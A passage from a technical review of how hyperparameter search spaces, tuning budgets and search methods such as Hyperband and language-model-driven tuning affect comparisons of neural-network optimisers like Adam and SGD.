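The choice of optimiser made little difference to a ResNet-32 image classifier on CIFAR-10, but a large difference to a Transformer, the design behind most language models, trained on the LM1B collection of English sentences. On the Transformer, Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps momentum needed, and matched SGD's final result in 25% of SGD's steps. A 2025 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), also found that SGD was the one common optimiser that lagged behind in language-model training. Optimisers can therefore still differ greatly after a thorough search.

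The best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude across the four workloads. On ImageNet, NAdam reached 77.1% validation accuracy with ResNet-50 at $\epsilon = 9475$, almost a trillion times Adam's usual default. The best published result with standard image processing had been 76.5%, using momentum.

### How Adam can become momentum

An $\epsilon$ in the thousands looks absurd for a constant meant to prevent division by zero. It makes sense because Adam includes momentum, as mentioned earlier, and needs a large $\epsilon$ to imitate it. Choi and colleagues define inclusion formally as a limit. In their notation for a general update rule, a rule $\mathcal{N}$ includes a rule $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every choice of $\mathcal{M}$'s hyperparameters $\phi$, there is a sequence $\psi^1, \psi^2, \dots$ of choices for $\mathcal{N}$ such that

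$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\mathcal{N}(H_t,\psi^i_t)=\mathcal{M}(H_t,\phi_t)$$

for every step $t$ and every history $H_t$. The limit is there for cases like Adam, which only approaches momentum as $\epsilon$ grows.

To see this, write $\alpha$ for Adam's learning rate and keep $\eta$ for momentum's. Momentum adds up fading gradients in $m_t$. Adam averages the same gradients, so if $\beta_1=\gamma$, its average is $(1-\gamma)m_t$ before the bias correction and $\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^t}m_t$ after it. Adam therefore subtracts

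$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^t}\,m_t$$

from the weights. Now set $\alpha_t=\epsilon\,\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}$. Most of the factors cancel, leaving

$$\frac{\eta\, m_t}{1+\sqrt{\hat v_t}/\epsilon}.$$

As $\epsilon$ grows, $\sqrt{\hat v_t}/\epsilon$ shrinks to zero and the step becomes $\eta\, m_t$, which is momentum's step. For this to hold, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $\epsilon$. It also has to rise briefly at the start to cancel the bias correction, but with $\gamma=0.9$ it is practically constant after 50 steps.

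Some numbers make this more concrete. Take two weights, one with gradients of about 0.01 and the other with gradients of about 1. Adam multiplies each weight's averaged gradient by $\alpha/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$:

| $\epsilon$ | Learning rate $\alpha$ | Multiplier for gradients of 0.01 | Multiplier for gradients of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 10 |
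| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99999 | 0.99900 | 1.001 |

At the default $\epsilon$, the multipliers differ a hundredfold, which cancels the difference in the gradients, so both weights move by about 0.001. With $\epsilon$ at 1,000, the multipliers are almost the same, so the weight with the larger gradients moves about a hundred times as far, as it would under momentum. The middle row falls between these two cases.

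By similar arguments, RMSProp with momentum includes momentum, and NAdam includes Nesterov momentum. The inclusion is exact for RMSProp in the TensorFlow version that Choi and colleagues used, where the running average of squared gradients starts at 1. A decay rate of 1 keeps the average at 1, so with $\epsilon=0$ dividing by its square root has no effect.

### What inclusion says about a real search

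At its best settings, a more general optimiser is guaranteed to do at least as well as its special case only if the search space includes the settings that imitate the special case. Wilson and colleagues' search space did not include them, because $\epsilon$ stayed at its default. Tuning $\epsilon$ without also changing the range of the learning rate would not have been enough. With $\epsilon=1000$ and a learning rate of 0.1, Adam multiplies its average gradient by only 0.0001, and training barely progresses.

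A limited search can miss the right settings even when they are in the search space. Choi and colleagues thought it quite possible that this would make inclusion useless in practice, but its predictions held within the margin of error whenever every hyperparameter was tuned.

Inclusion doesn't show that Adam's distinctive feature, its separate scaling of each weight, helps. In the 16-trial VGG search, the final range for Adam's $\epsilon$ was from a million to ten billion. At those values Adam is practically equivalent to momentum, so the tie shows that a search can find settings where Adam imitates momentum. The second VGG experiment, which kept the default $\epsilon$, is better evidence for Adam as people normally use it.

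In the final ranges for the two DeepOBS problems, $\epsilon$ is also at least 1, and on CIFAR-100 it is at least 100. Adam's lead over momentum there is therefore unlikely to come from its per-weight scaling. It might come from the bias correction, which makes Adam's first steps longer than momentum's, or from a luckier search.

### Why identical ranges are unfair

Giving every optimiser the same ranges can be unfair, because learning rates are not comparable across update rules. A shared range can suit one optimiser and exclude the good values of another.

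Schneider and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for SGD, momentum and Adam, but this did little harm in most cases because the range was so wide. The best learning rates on the eight problems ran from 0.004 to 1.58 for SGD, from 0.00001 to 0.04 for momentum, and from 0.00016 to 0.04 for Adam. A narrower shared range of 0.01 to 1, which looks reasonable to anyone used to SGD, would have contained the best value on five problems for SGD, but on only one each for momentum and Adam.

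Giving each optimiser a range of the same width, centred in a different place, does not help either. Adam's $\epsilon$ has no counterpart in SGD, and even hyperparameters that play similar roles can behave differently. For example, Nesterov momentum tolerates larger momentum coefficients than ordinary momentum does. Choi and colleagues conclude that each optimiser needs its own search space, even though this leaves room for judgement.

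They cite Wilson and colleagues as an example of giving every optimiser the "same" search space, which isn't quite accurate because the learning rate ranges differed. On CIFAR-10, the range was 0.01 to 2 for SGD and 0.00005 to 0.005 for Adam. Wilson and colleagues tuned the same list of hyperparameters for each optimiser. That was also uneven, since the list covered both of SGD's hyperparameters, the learning rate and its decay, but left out three of Adam's.

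The extreme case is to give every optimiser identical settings. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026), which compares six optimisers combined with different loss functions, quotes Choi and colleagues on the importance of the search space as a reason to hold all hyperparameters fixed. The importance of the search space is actually a reason against fixing them. Fixed settings remove the variation due to tuning, but each optimiser's result then depends on how well those settings happen to suit it.

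### Best values at the edge of a range

If the best value is at the end of the range searched, results were still improving there, and a better value may lie outside the range. Wilson and colleagues extended the range when this happened. For example, if the best of the learning rates 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 was 2, they tried 4, and if 4 was better, they tried 8.

In DeepOBS, the best learning rate for momentum on the Fashion-MNIST autoencoder was 0.00001, the lowest of the 36 tried. A lower rate might have improved the loss of 59.23, but the momentum coefficient of 0.99 probably mattered more. It makes momentum's steps up to 100 times as long as SGD's at the same learning rate, so a rate of about 0.00004 should have roughly matched the step length of SGD's best run. The grid included that rate, and it did worse than 0.00001.

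Edge checks can also partly make up for shared ranges. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* mostly used one grid of learning rates, weight decays and gradient-clipping thresholds for all its optimisers and relied on edge checks to correct it. This works only if the researchers keep extending the grid until the best values no longer lie at its edge, which, as described earlier, they did not always do.

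An edge check cannot reveal the effect of a hyperparameter that was held fixed. Wilson and colleagues checked the edges of their learning-rate grids but missed the effect of $\epsilon$, which they did not vary.

Dahl and colleagues give another example, involving warm-up. In the CIFAR-10 comparison mentioned earlier, in which Nesterov momentum had a lower test error than AdamW, they tuned only the learning rate. Then they changed one detail of the network, the spacing at which its last block samples the image. Nesterov momentum's error rose from 3.76% to 7.26%, while AdamW's rose only from 4.07% to 4.20%. Adding 1,000 steps of warm-up brought Nesterov momentum's error back down to 3.78%. Anyone who had kept the warm-up at zero would have concluded that AdamW was much better for the modified network.

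### Searching coupled hyperparameters

When $\epsilon$ is large, Adam's step depends mainly on the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$. Doubling both leaves the step almost unchanged, so the good settings form a diagonal band on a chart of $\alpha$ against $\epsilon$. Sampling the two independently puts many trials outside this band. Choi and colleagues therefore searched over $\epsilon$ and $\alpha/\epsilon$, both on log scales, and computed $\alpha$ from them. For RMSProp they used $\alpha/\sqrt\epsilon$, because their version adds $\epsilon$ inside the square root.

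Their final ranges for Adam on ResNet-50 show how many trials this saves. The ratio ran from 1 to 100 and $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 100, so the learning rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10,000. Drawing $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ separately would require a learning rate range of six factors of ten to cover the same settings, compared with two for the ratio. Two thirds of the trials would then have a ratio outside the intended range, leaving about 17 useful trials out of 50.

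The same coordinates are less suitable when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because Adam's steps then hardly depend on $\epsilon$ and the learning rate matters rather than its ratio to $\epsilon$. Adam's defaults give a ratio of $0.001/10^{-8}$, or 100,000, but the ranges listed for searches that varied $\epsilon$ never go above 10,000. In the final search on the LM1B Transformer, the ratio was at most 1,000, so a trial could only have a learning rate of 0.001 if $\epsilon$ was at least $10^{-6}$. The best $\epsilon$ in such a search therefore partly reflects the choice of coordinates. The span of ten orders of magnitude is good evidence that no single value suits every workload, but it does not mean that every tenfold change in $\epsilon$ matters.

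### The objection that Choi and colleagues knew where to look

Choi and colleagues chose separate ranges for each workload, starting from guesses based on experience and narrowing them after exploratory trials. Some guesses were poor. For Adam on ResNet-32, the first range listed for $\epsilon$ ends at 0.00001 and the final one starts at 0.001. The exploratory trials did not count towards the budget of 100 trials. On ResNet-50 and the LM1B Transformer, the best error had mostly levelled off after 16 trials in the final ranges, which suggests that much of the tuning had gone into finding those ranges.

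Someone with 50 trials and no such experience might not get the same results. Inclusion also predicts that Adam will never lose to momentum, but the same result would appear if the researchers had tuned Adam well and momentum carelessly. Agreement with the prediction therefore cannot rule out a bias in favour of the more general methods.

Several things make a large bias unlikely. Every optimiser had its own exploratory search, and SGD and momentum have fewer hyperparameters, so their search spaces are easier to cover. The researchers reproduced the earlier rankings before obtaining different ones. They published the initial and final ranges, so outsiders can criticise those ranges in detail.

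The objection also does little to weaken the more basic claim that the search space can change a ranking. Two defensible search spaces that give different winners are enough to show that, however the researchers found them. Dahl and colleagues later got clearly different results from AdamW alone by searching a narrow space and then a broader one that contained it. The objection matters more for the practical advice to expect Adam to match momentum, which assumes that the user can find good ranges.

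### Later evidence on epsilon

Choi and colleagues recommend tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters when tens of runs are possible, and they expect anyone who fixes $\epsilon$ at its default to justify that choice. Recent results make it fairly easy to justify for language models.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested AdamW in short runs of 2,000 steps on a language model that combines Transformer and state-space layers. At the best learning rate, changing $\epsilon$ between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$ moved the loss by less than 0.07. At $10^{-4}$, the loss rose by 0.10 in a narrow network and by 0.30 in one four times as wide, because AdamW had begun to behave like SGD. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a memory-saving variant of Adam had almost the same loss for every $\epsilon$ from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-10}$.

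*A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the simpler problem of recovering a matrix from measurements. Adam's own steps keep the weights jittering, so the gradients never vanish and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ has a floor. At learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, the floor is between about $5\times10^{-10}$ and $5\times10^{-9}$, just below the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. Lowering $\epsilon$ below the floor has little effect because the floor is then larger than $\epsilon$, while raising $\epsilon$ well above the default does change the steps. Minibatch noise usually raises the floor.

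However, some popular language-model codebases set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ by default, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model. Lowering it to $10^{-8}$ made that model's loss fall faster and steadied early training. An AdamW baseline that keeps the larger default may therefore be weaker than it needs to be, even with a well-tuned learning rate. Leaving $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ or below looks safe for language models, but this evidence doesn't extend to image classifiers like those for which Choi and colleagues found much larger values.

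### SGD ahead of Adam again

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which SGD with momentum beats Adam. In one, a Vision Transformer was trained for a single pass over ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images, with a batch size of 256, and SGD's final training loss was about 12% lower than Adam's. Each method had its own range of learning rates. In one of the other experiments, the best learning rates moved towards an edge of the range as batch size increased, so the researchers added more values.

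This does not contradict inclusion, because Adam could not turn into momentum when the listed grids don't vary $\epsilon$. The researchers also kept $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal, to give Adam the same number of free hyperparameters as SGD. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) had found that equal betas work well for language models across a range of batch sizes. But at batch sizes close to 1, Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the betas separately brought Adam closer to SGD.

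Their result is informative about per-weight scaling, but it is not evidence against Adam with every hyperparameter free. Restricting $\epsilon$ helps to reveal the effect of the scaling, because if Adam could imitate momentum, it would tie with SGD wherever the scaling did harm.

Zhang and colleagues also vary two things that Choi and colleagues held constant, batch size and network design. In most of their settings, the advantage shifts from SGD to Adam as the batch size grows, which supports Choi and colleagues' caution about batch size. Network design can matter as much. With the same grids throughout, SGD's loss on a ResNet-50 was 13% lower than Adam's, but Adam was about 12% ahead after three changes to the network's layers. The search space may well be the main reason that published studies disagreed about the same workloads, as Choi and colleagues suggest, but batch size and network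 design can also reverse a ranking.

Optimisers sometimes perform too similarly to rank, even after tuning. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each pairing of network and optimiser on financial time series, and the optimisers that had tied before were still statistically indistinguishable afterwards.

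## The number of trials

Running more trials makes it more likely that one will land near a good setting in the search space, but it helps some methods more than others. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials for each of two text classifiers on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, but a convolutional neural network overtook it with more. Someone who saw only the best of the 50 trials for each classifier would therefore have picked the network, even if they could run only five trials themselves and could expect higher accuracy from logistic regression.

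These were two models, but the same thing can happen with optimisers. A tuning curve therefore gives a fuller result, because it plots the expected error of the best trial against the number of trials.

### Calculating the expected best

A researcher who has recorded $N$ random trials can use them to estimate what a search with only $k$ trials would typically have found, without repeating the $k$-trial search many times.

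Write $X$ for the validation error of one random trial. The best of $k$ independent trials has an error above $x$ only if all $k$ of them do, so

$$P(\text{best of } k > x) = P(X > x)^k .$$

Nobody knows the true distribution of $X$, but the recorded trials approximate it. Sort their errors from lowest to highest, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_N$, and imagine drawing $k$ of them at random, putting each back before the next draw. The chance that every draw has rank $i$ or worse is $\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^k$. Subtracting the chance that every draw has rank $i+1$ or worse leaves the chance that $x_i$ is the best one drawn. The expected best error is therefore

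$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\left[\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{N-i}{N}\right)^k\right].$$

Dodge and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for accuracy, where the best trial has the highest value. One of their printed equations mistakenly divides by the number of trials allowed ($k$ here) instead of the number recorded ($N$). Teja S and colleagues repeat the derivation with the right divisor.

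The invented Adam trials from the first section illustrate the formula. Four of the five finished, with errors of 8.4%, 9.6%, 11.8% and 12.9%. If we treat these errors as independent random draws, the weights for $k=2$ are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the expected best error is 9.7%.

This estimate is slightly too pessimistic. Drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice, whereas a real second trial would be a new one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that for $k$ above 1 the formula makes a method look worse on average than it is, unless every trial gives the same result. Their remedy is to average over all sets of $k$ different trials. The trial ranked $i$ is the best in its set when the other $k-1$ members come from the $N-i$ trials ranked below it, so the estimate becomes

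$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\,x_i ,$$

where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials from $N$. The two formulas give these results for the Adam example:

| Trials allowed | Expected best error, with replacement | Expected best error, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 8.4% |

The new optimiser in that example had an error of 9.0%. Adam needs four trials to beat that error according to one estimate and three according to the other.

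Four recorded trials are far too few for real use. For a given $k$, the bias shrinks as $N$ grows, but it can still matter with larger samples. Tang and colleagues fitted distributions to real results from two document classifiers and simulated searches from them. With 25 recorded trials and budgets of 20 to 25, the biased estimate put the wrong classifier ahead on average. They also tested 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the recorded trials. With 50 recorded trials and a budget of 20, these intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

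A biased estimator can be better than an unbiased one if its variance is lower, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) also compares the estimators by variance and mean squared error. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) found that the two estimators differ little compared with the variation between samples of trials, and introduced confidence bands for the whole tuning curve. Recording more trials is probably a better use of effort than choosing carefully between the estimators. Neither can be used to predict the result of running more trials than the researcher recorded.

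The fifth Adam trial diverged, and the result depends on how it is counted. If it counts as an error of 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, the expected error of a single trial rises from 10.7% to 26.5%. Choi and colleagues continued each search until it had produced the planned number of feasible trials, so failed runs did not use up the budget. This rule favours an optimiser that diverges in much of its search space, because it ignores the compute a user would spend on failed runs.

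### When a harder-to-tune optimiser overtakes

Take two invented optimisers, E and F. E reaches an error of 5% in a tenth of its search space and 10% elsewhere, while F gives 7% everywhere. The chance that $k$ random trials of E all miss the good region is $0.9^k$, so E's expected best error is

$$5 + 5\,(0.9^k).$$

The third column below shows the effect of halving E's search space around the good region, so that a fifth of the remaining space is good.

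| Trials | E, a tenth of the space good | E, a fifth of the space good | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 7.2% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 7.0% |

E beats F from nine trials onwards with the original search space and from five with the smaller one. At four trials, the smaller space gives 7.05%, so F is still just ahead. Doubling the original space would delay E's win until the eighteenth trial. The update rules are the same in every case, so anyone who reports that E beats F also needs to state the number of trials and the search space.

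Optimisers can also sensibly be compared on criteria other than expected error. With seven trials in the original space, 52% of searches find E's good region, so E beats F more often than not. E's expected error is still 7.4%, because the searches that miss this region end at 10%. A user who can run only one search may care more about avoiding a 10% error.

Real optimisers also differ in how much performance they lose when the tuning budget is small. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* that a single random setting from a pool of 23 falls short of the pool's best by 13.7% on average for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, they estimate that both shortfalls are below 1%.

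### Adam and SGD on nine tasks

Teja S and colleagues applied this approach to SGD, AdaGrad and Adam. For each optimiser and task, they drew settings from the optimiser's distribution, trained a network with each setting, and collected the results in a library much larger than the tuning budget. They could then simulate a search with $k$ trials as often as they liked by drawing $k$ results from the library and keeping the best.

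They used eight tasks from DeepOBS and added a classifier of IMDb film reviews. They treated each choice of which hyperparameters to tune as a separate optimiser, which gave ten in total. They tuned only the learning rate in one version of Adam and all four hyperparameters in another. The SGD variants differed in whether momentum and weight decay were off, fixed or tuned.

At every budget, Adam with only the learning rate tuned was the variant most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters did worse at small budgets but came within 2–3% at large ones. The leading SGD variants were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones, where their curves had flattened. For both Adam and SGD, tuning extra hyperparameters lowered average accuracy on the classification tasks up to about 16 trials. With more trials, it helped on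 some tasks.

The gaps of 20% and 10% are averages over very different tasks. Teja S and colleagues also give a score for each task, averaged over budgets with more weight on the small ones. This table compares Adam with an SGD variant whose momentum was fixed at 0.9 and weight decay at 0.00001, so both had only a learning rate to tune:

| Task | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 78.8% | 81.0% |
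| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 42.0% | 38.8% |
| IMDb accuracy | 85.9% | 78.7% |
| MNIST autoencoder loss (lower is better) | 28.9 | 54.0 |

One SGD variant beat Adam on CIFAR-10, and another, without weight decay, matched it on CIFAR-100. Adam's advantage came largely from other tasks, especially the autoencoder, so someone training an image classifier has less reason to prefer Adam than the averages suggest.

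### What counts as a realistic budget

These results seem to conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, who found that the more general update rules never did worse than their special cases when tuned with tens to hundreds of trials. If that many trials is realistic, a user can tune everything without worrying about how hard an optimiser is to tune. Teja S and colleagues reply that Choi and colleagues chose the search spaces separately for each problem, which assumes knowledge that someone with a new problem does not have.

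In the E and F example, if preliminary trials narrow E's search space until half of it is good, E beats F from the second trial of the final search onward. Counting only the final search makes E look much easier to tune than it was.

The two studies also searched different values of Adam's $\epsilon$. Teja S and colleagues sampled it between $10^{-8}$ and 1, whereas the final ranges of Choi and colleagues for two of the same tasks, CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace*, start at 1 or higher. Adam behaves like momentum when $\epsilon$ is large enough, so Teja S and colleagues were unlikely to test settings where it does, while Choi and colleagues were likely to. The number of trials was therefore not the only difference between the studies.

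Each kind of budget is realistic for some users. A team that has trained many similar networks already knows roughly where to search, so the results of Choi and colleagues are the better guide for it. An automated tuning service that receives unfamiliar tasks is closer to the setting that Teja S and colleagues studied.

Their experiment hardly tests whether others can reuse the distributions either, because the distributions were calibrated on the benchmark's own tasks. A new task might need a learning rate that was rare among those tasks, so the curves probably overstate how well the distributions would work elsewhere.

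This affects every optimiser in the study, and it is hard to say which gained most. SGD's fixed momentum and weight decay values also came from the calibration, while Adam's fixed values came from Kingma and Ba's original paper. If anything, this difference should have helped SGD. The description of the calibration mentions only DeepOBS tasks, so it may not have included the IMDb classifier. Adam led by about seven points on that classifier, which is encouraging for Adam but is only one task.

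*Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) runs a better test, using NAdamW on the AlgoPerf workloads. It leaves out one workload at a time, builds a list of five settings from the results on the others, and tries the list on the one left out. On most workloads, the five settings did as well as at least 15 random trials from a broad search space, so tuning on old workloads can reduce the number of trials needed on a new one. On ad-click prediction and translation, however, the list did no better than five random trials.

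### AdamW with a narrow and a broad space

The trade-off between budget and search space also appears within a single update rule. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW over two search spaces, with every range on a logarithmic scale:

| Hyperparameter | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| $1-\beta_1$ | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |
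| $\beta_2$ | 0.999 | 0.999 |

They trained each of eight workloads with 100 quasirandom settings from each space. To simulate a budget of 20 trials, they drew 20 of the 100 results with replacement and kept the best, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The medians were:

| Workload | Metric | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction | Loss (lower is better) | 0.12401 | 0.12409 |
| MRI reconstruction | Similarity (higher is better) | 0.7347 | 0.7343 |
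| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Error (lower is better) | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Vision Transformer on ImageNet | Error (lower is better) | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Conformer speech recogniser | Word error rate (lower is better) | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSpeech speech recogniser | Word error rate (lower is better) | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Molecular property prediction | Mean average precision (higher is better) | 0.282 | 0.276 |
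| Translation | BLEU score (higher is better) | 31.35 | 31.00 |

The narrow space has the better median on all eight workloads. Dahl and colleagues conclude that it does markedly better on every one, but "markedly" is too strong for ad clicks and MRI reconstruction, where the difference is about 0.06%.

The quartiles of the simulated searches are also good evidence that the narrow space is better on seven of the eight workloads. On those seven, the middle half of its results lies entirely on the better side of the broad space's middle half. On the eighth, ad clicks, the two spaces are close to a tie, with almost identical quartiles. The broad space's printed median for ad clicks lies outside its own quartiles, which is impossible, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. The narrow space's figures for the Vision Transformer have the same fault, but the narrow space does better there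 whichever number is right.

The small share of broad trials that fall inside the narrow ranges explains much of the result. On a logarithmic scale, the narrow range covers 39% of the broad range for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay, so about 10% of broad trials fall inside both. A search of 20 trials has about two of these on average, and roughly one search in eight has none. Even the trials inside both ranges have a random $\beta_1$, whereas the narrow space keeps it at the usual 0.9.

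With enough trials, the broad space would do at least as well as the narrow one, which it contains. But with only 20 trials, a researcher who tuned a new method over a well-chosen narrow space and AdamW over the broad one could report a gain of a point or more on ImageNet even if the new method were no better. Both spaces look reasonable, so this could easily happen by accident.

### Tuning one optimiser or trying several

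In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) studied how the tuning budget affects fifteen optimisers. They used the eight DeepOBS problems, four learning-rate schedules and four budgets: one run with the default settings, and 25, 50 and 75 trials of random search. They tuned with one random seed, then ran each winning setting with ten. The study took 53,760 runs, or 112 for each combination of optimiser, problem and schedule.

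No optimiser was best in every case, and rankings changed with the tuning budget and the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, tuning for 50 trials gave a median improvement of about 3.4% over the defaults. With 75 trials and a learning rate that rose, stayed level and then fell, the median improvement was about 5.2%. Extra trials brought diminishing returns, and tuning made little difference for some optimisers and problems.

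The last 25 trials of the largest budget came from a smaller search space that contained the best 20% of the first 50 trials. Any gain between 50 and 75 trials therefore reflects both the extra trials and the better ranges.

Schmidt and colleagues also found that running several optimisers once each with their default settings, and keeping the best, worked about as well as tuning a single optimiser. For example, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound, a variant of Adam that limits its step sizes, was generally within the range of the tuned optimisers, except on the two autoencoder problems. Trying several optimisers may work well because each update rule has its own built-in schedule, so it is a bit like trying several schedules.

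On this view, the choice of update rule is one more hyperparameter, and a user can spend trials on it like any other. But Schmidt and colleagues picked out Adam and AdaBound after seeing all the results, whereas a user would have to choose before seeing any. The choice matters because SGD, momentum and Nesterov momentum did badly on several problems with their default settings.

The study includes no Transformers or ImageNet-sized problems, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for more complicated tasks. They used similar search distributions for similar hyperparameters when an optimiser's designers gave no guidance. This can put some methods at a disadvantage, but they argue that a method published without a search space has a flaw that the benchmark should reflect, since a user would face the same difficulty.

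### Stopping bad trials early

In all the tuning curves so far, a trial is a complete training run. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020) object in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?* that nobody tunes this way. If the loss explodes in the first few minutes, a person stops the run and tries something else. Random search runs every bad setting to completion, so it exaggerates the compute needed to tune a sensitive optimiser.

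They propose using Hyperband, a search method that trains many settings briefly and only the promising ones for longer. Suppose a full run takes 81 epochs, or passes through the data. Hyperband first trains 81 random settings for one epoch each and keeps the best 27. It trains those for three epochs each, the best nine for nine, the best three for 27, and the best one for the full 81. Each of the five stages takes 81 epochs in total, so the search examines 81 settings with the compute of five full runs. Some good settings start slowly, so Hyperband runs further rounds with fewer settings and longer first stages. The last round trains five settings in full.

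Early stopping can lower the budget at which E overtakes F. If E's bad settings can be identified after a tenth of a run, trying nine random settings of E uses about as much compute as two full runs on average, including the compute for finishing a bad run when none of the nine is good. E therefore overtakes F at a budget of about two full runs instead of nine. F gains nothing from early stopping because all its settings are equally good.

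To check whether Hyperband resembles human tuning, Xiong and colleagues asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD on CIFAR-10. The rates ran from 0.00000001 to 10, and participants could stop or pause runs at any time. Their average progress was closer to Hyperband's than to random search's. This is weak evidence, because the experiment covered one hyperparameter on one task with an unstated number of people, and several of the learning rates were far too small to be useful. Even without the experiment, though, it is fairly obvious that people stop bad runs.

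The main comparison covered seven optimisers on six tasks, with one search space for all of them. The scores below are averages over the search, with more weight on its early part, after tuning every hyperparameter:

| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Face-image autoencoder loss (lower is better) | 0.1407 | 0.1389 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 71.5 | 85.2 |
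| Protein-network classification | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Simulated walking robot, reward | 2,978 | 4,080 |

SGD was level with Adam on the image classifiers but well behind on paraphrases and the walking robot. On the protein network, SGD scored 76.8% and Adam 95.1% when only their learning rates were tuned, but SGD was slightly ahead when all their hyperparameters were tuned.

Xiong and colleagues attribute SGD's good results on image classification mainly to early stopping, and contrast them with the findings of Teja S and colleagues. But SGD had also done well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under random search, and the two studies used different networks. Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for up to 200 epochs, and they note that the CIFAR-100 accuracies in the earlier study were below 50%. Their argument is sound, but showing that early stopping changes the ranking would require running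 both search methods on the same tasks.

Early stopping can also bias the comparison against configurations that improve late. A high learning rate often performs poorly until the schedule lowers it, and an update rule may start slowly but finish well. Hyperband's longer rounds reduce this bias but do not remove it. Random search with full runs is fairer to such configurations, though Hyperband's use of compute is closer to a careful user's.

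Hyperband also makes tuning curves harder to estimate. The best-of-$k$ formulas require trials that do not affect one another, but Hyperband keeps training a setting only if it performs better than others. Estimating the curve therefore requires repeating the whole search, as Xiong and colleagues did. Teja S and colleagues chose random search partly because these repeats would have taken too much computation.

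### When a language model chooses the trials

Some recent search tools use a language model to choose each setting. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) built one, LLMTuna, for *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, a study of synthetic training data. At each step, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their experiments) receives every earlier setting with its result, a description of each hyperparameter and a summary of the training code. It then proposes the next setting. A search ends after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row fail to improve the best result by more than 0.001 bits per byte, a measure of how well the trained model predicts text.

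Stern and colleagues compared LLMTuna with a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a standard method that models where good and bad trials fall and samples more often near the good ones. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its 10th trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd trial and did not improve in its last eight. They ran one search with each method, on one training task, so luck may explain some of the difference.

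A larger comparison favours the standard methods. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model, including the model's size. They gave each method 24 hours on one graphics processor, with five minutes per trial, and repeated every search with three seeds. The starting settings gave about 0.991 bits per byte. In these results, the language model doing the tuning was Qwen3.5-27B, and failed trials are those that ran out of memory.

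| Search method | Average best result (bits per byte) | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model free to edit the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model choosing values for the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

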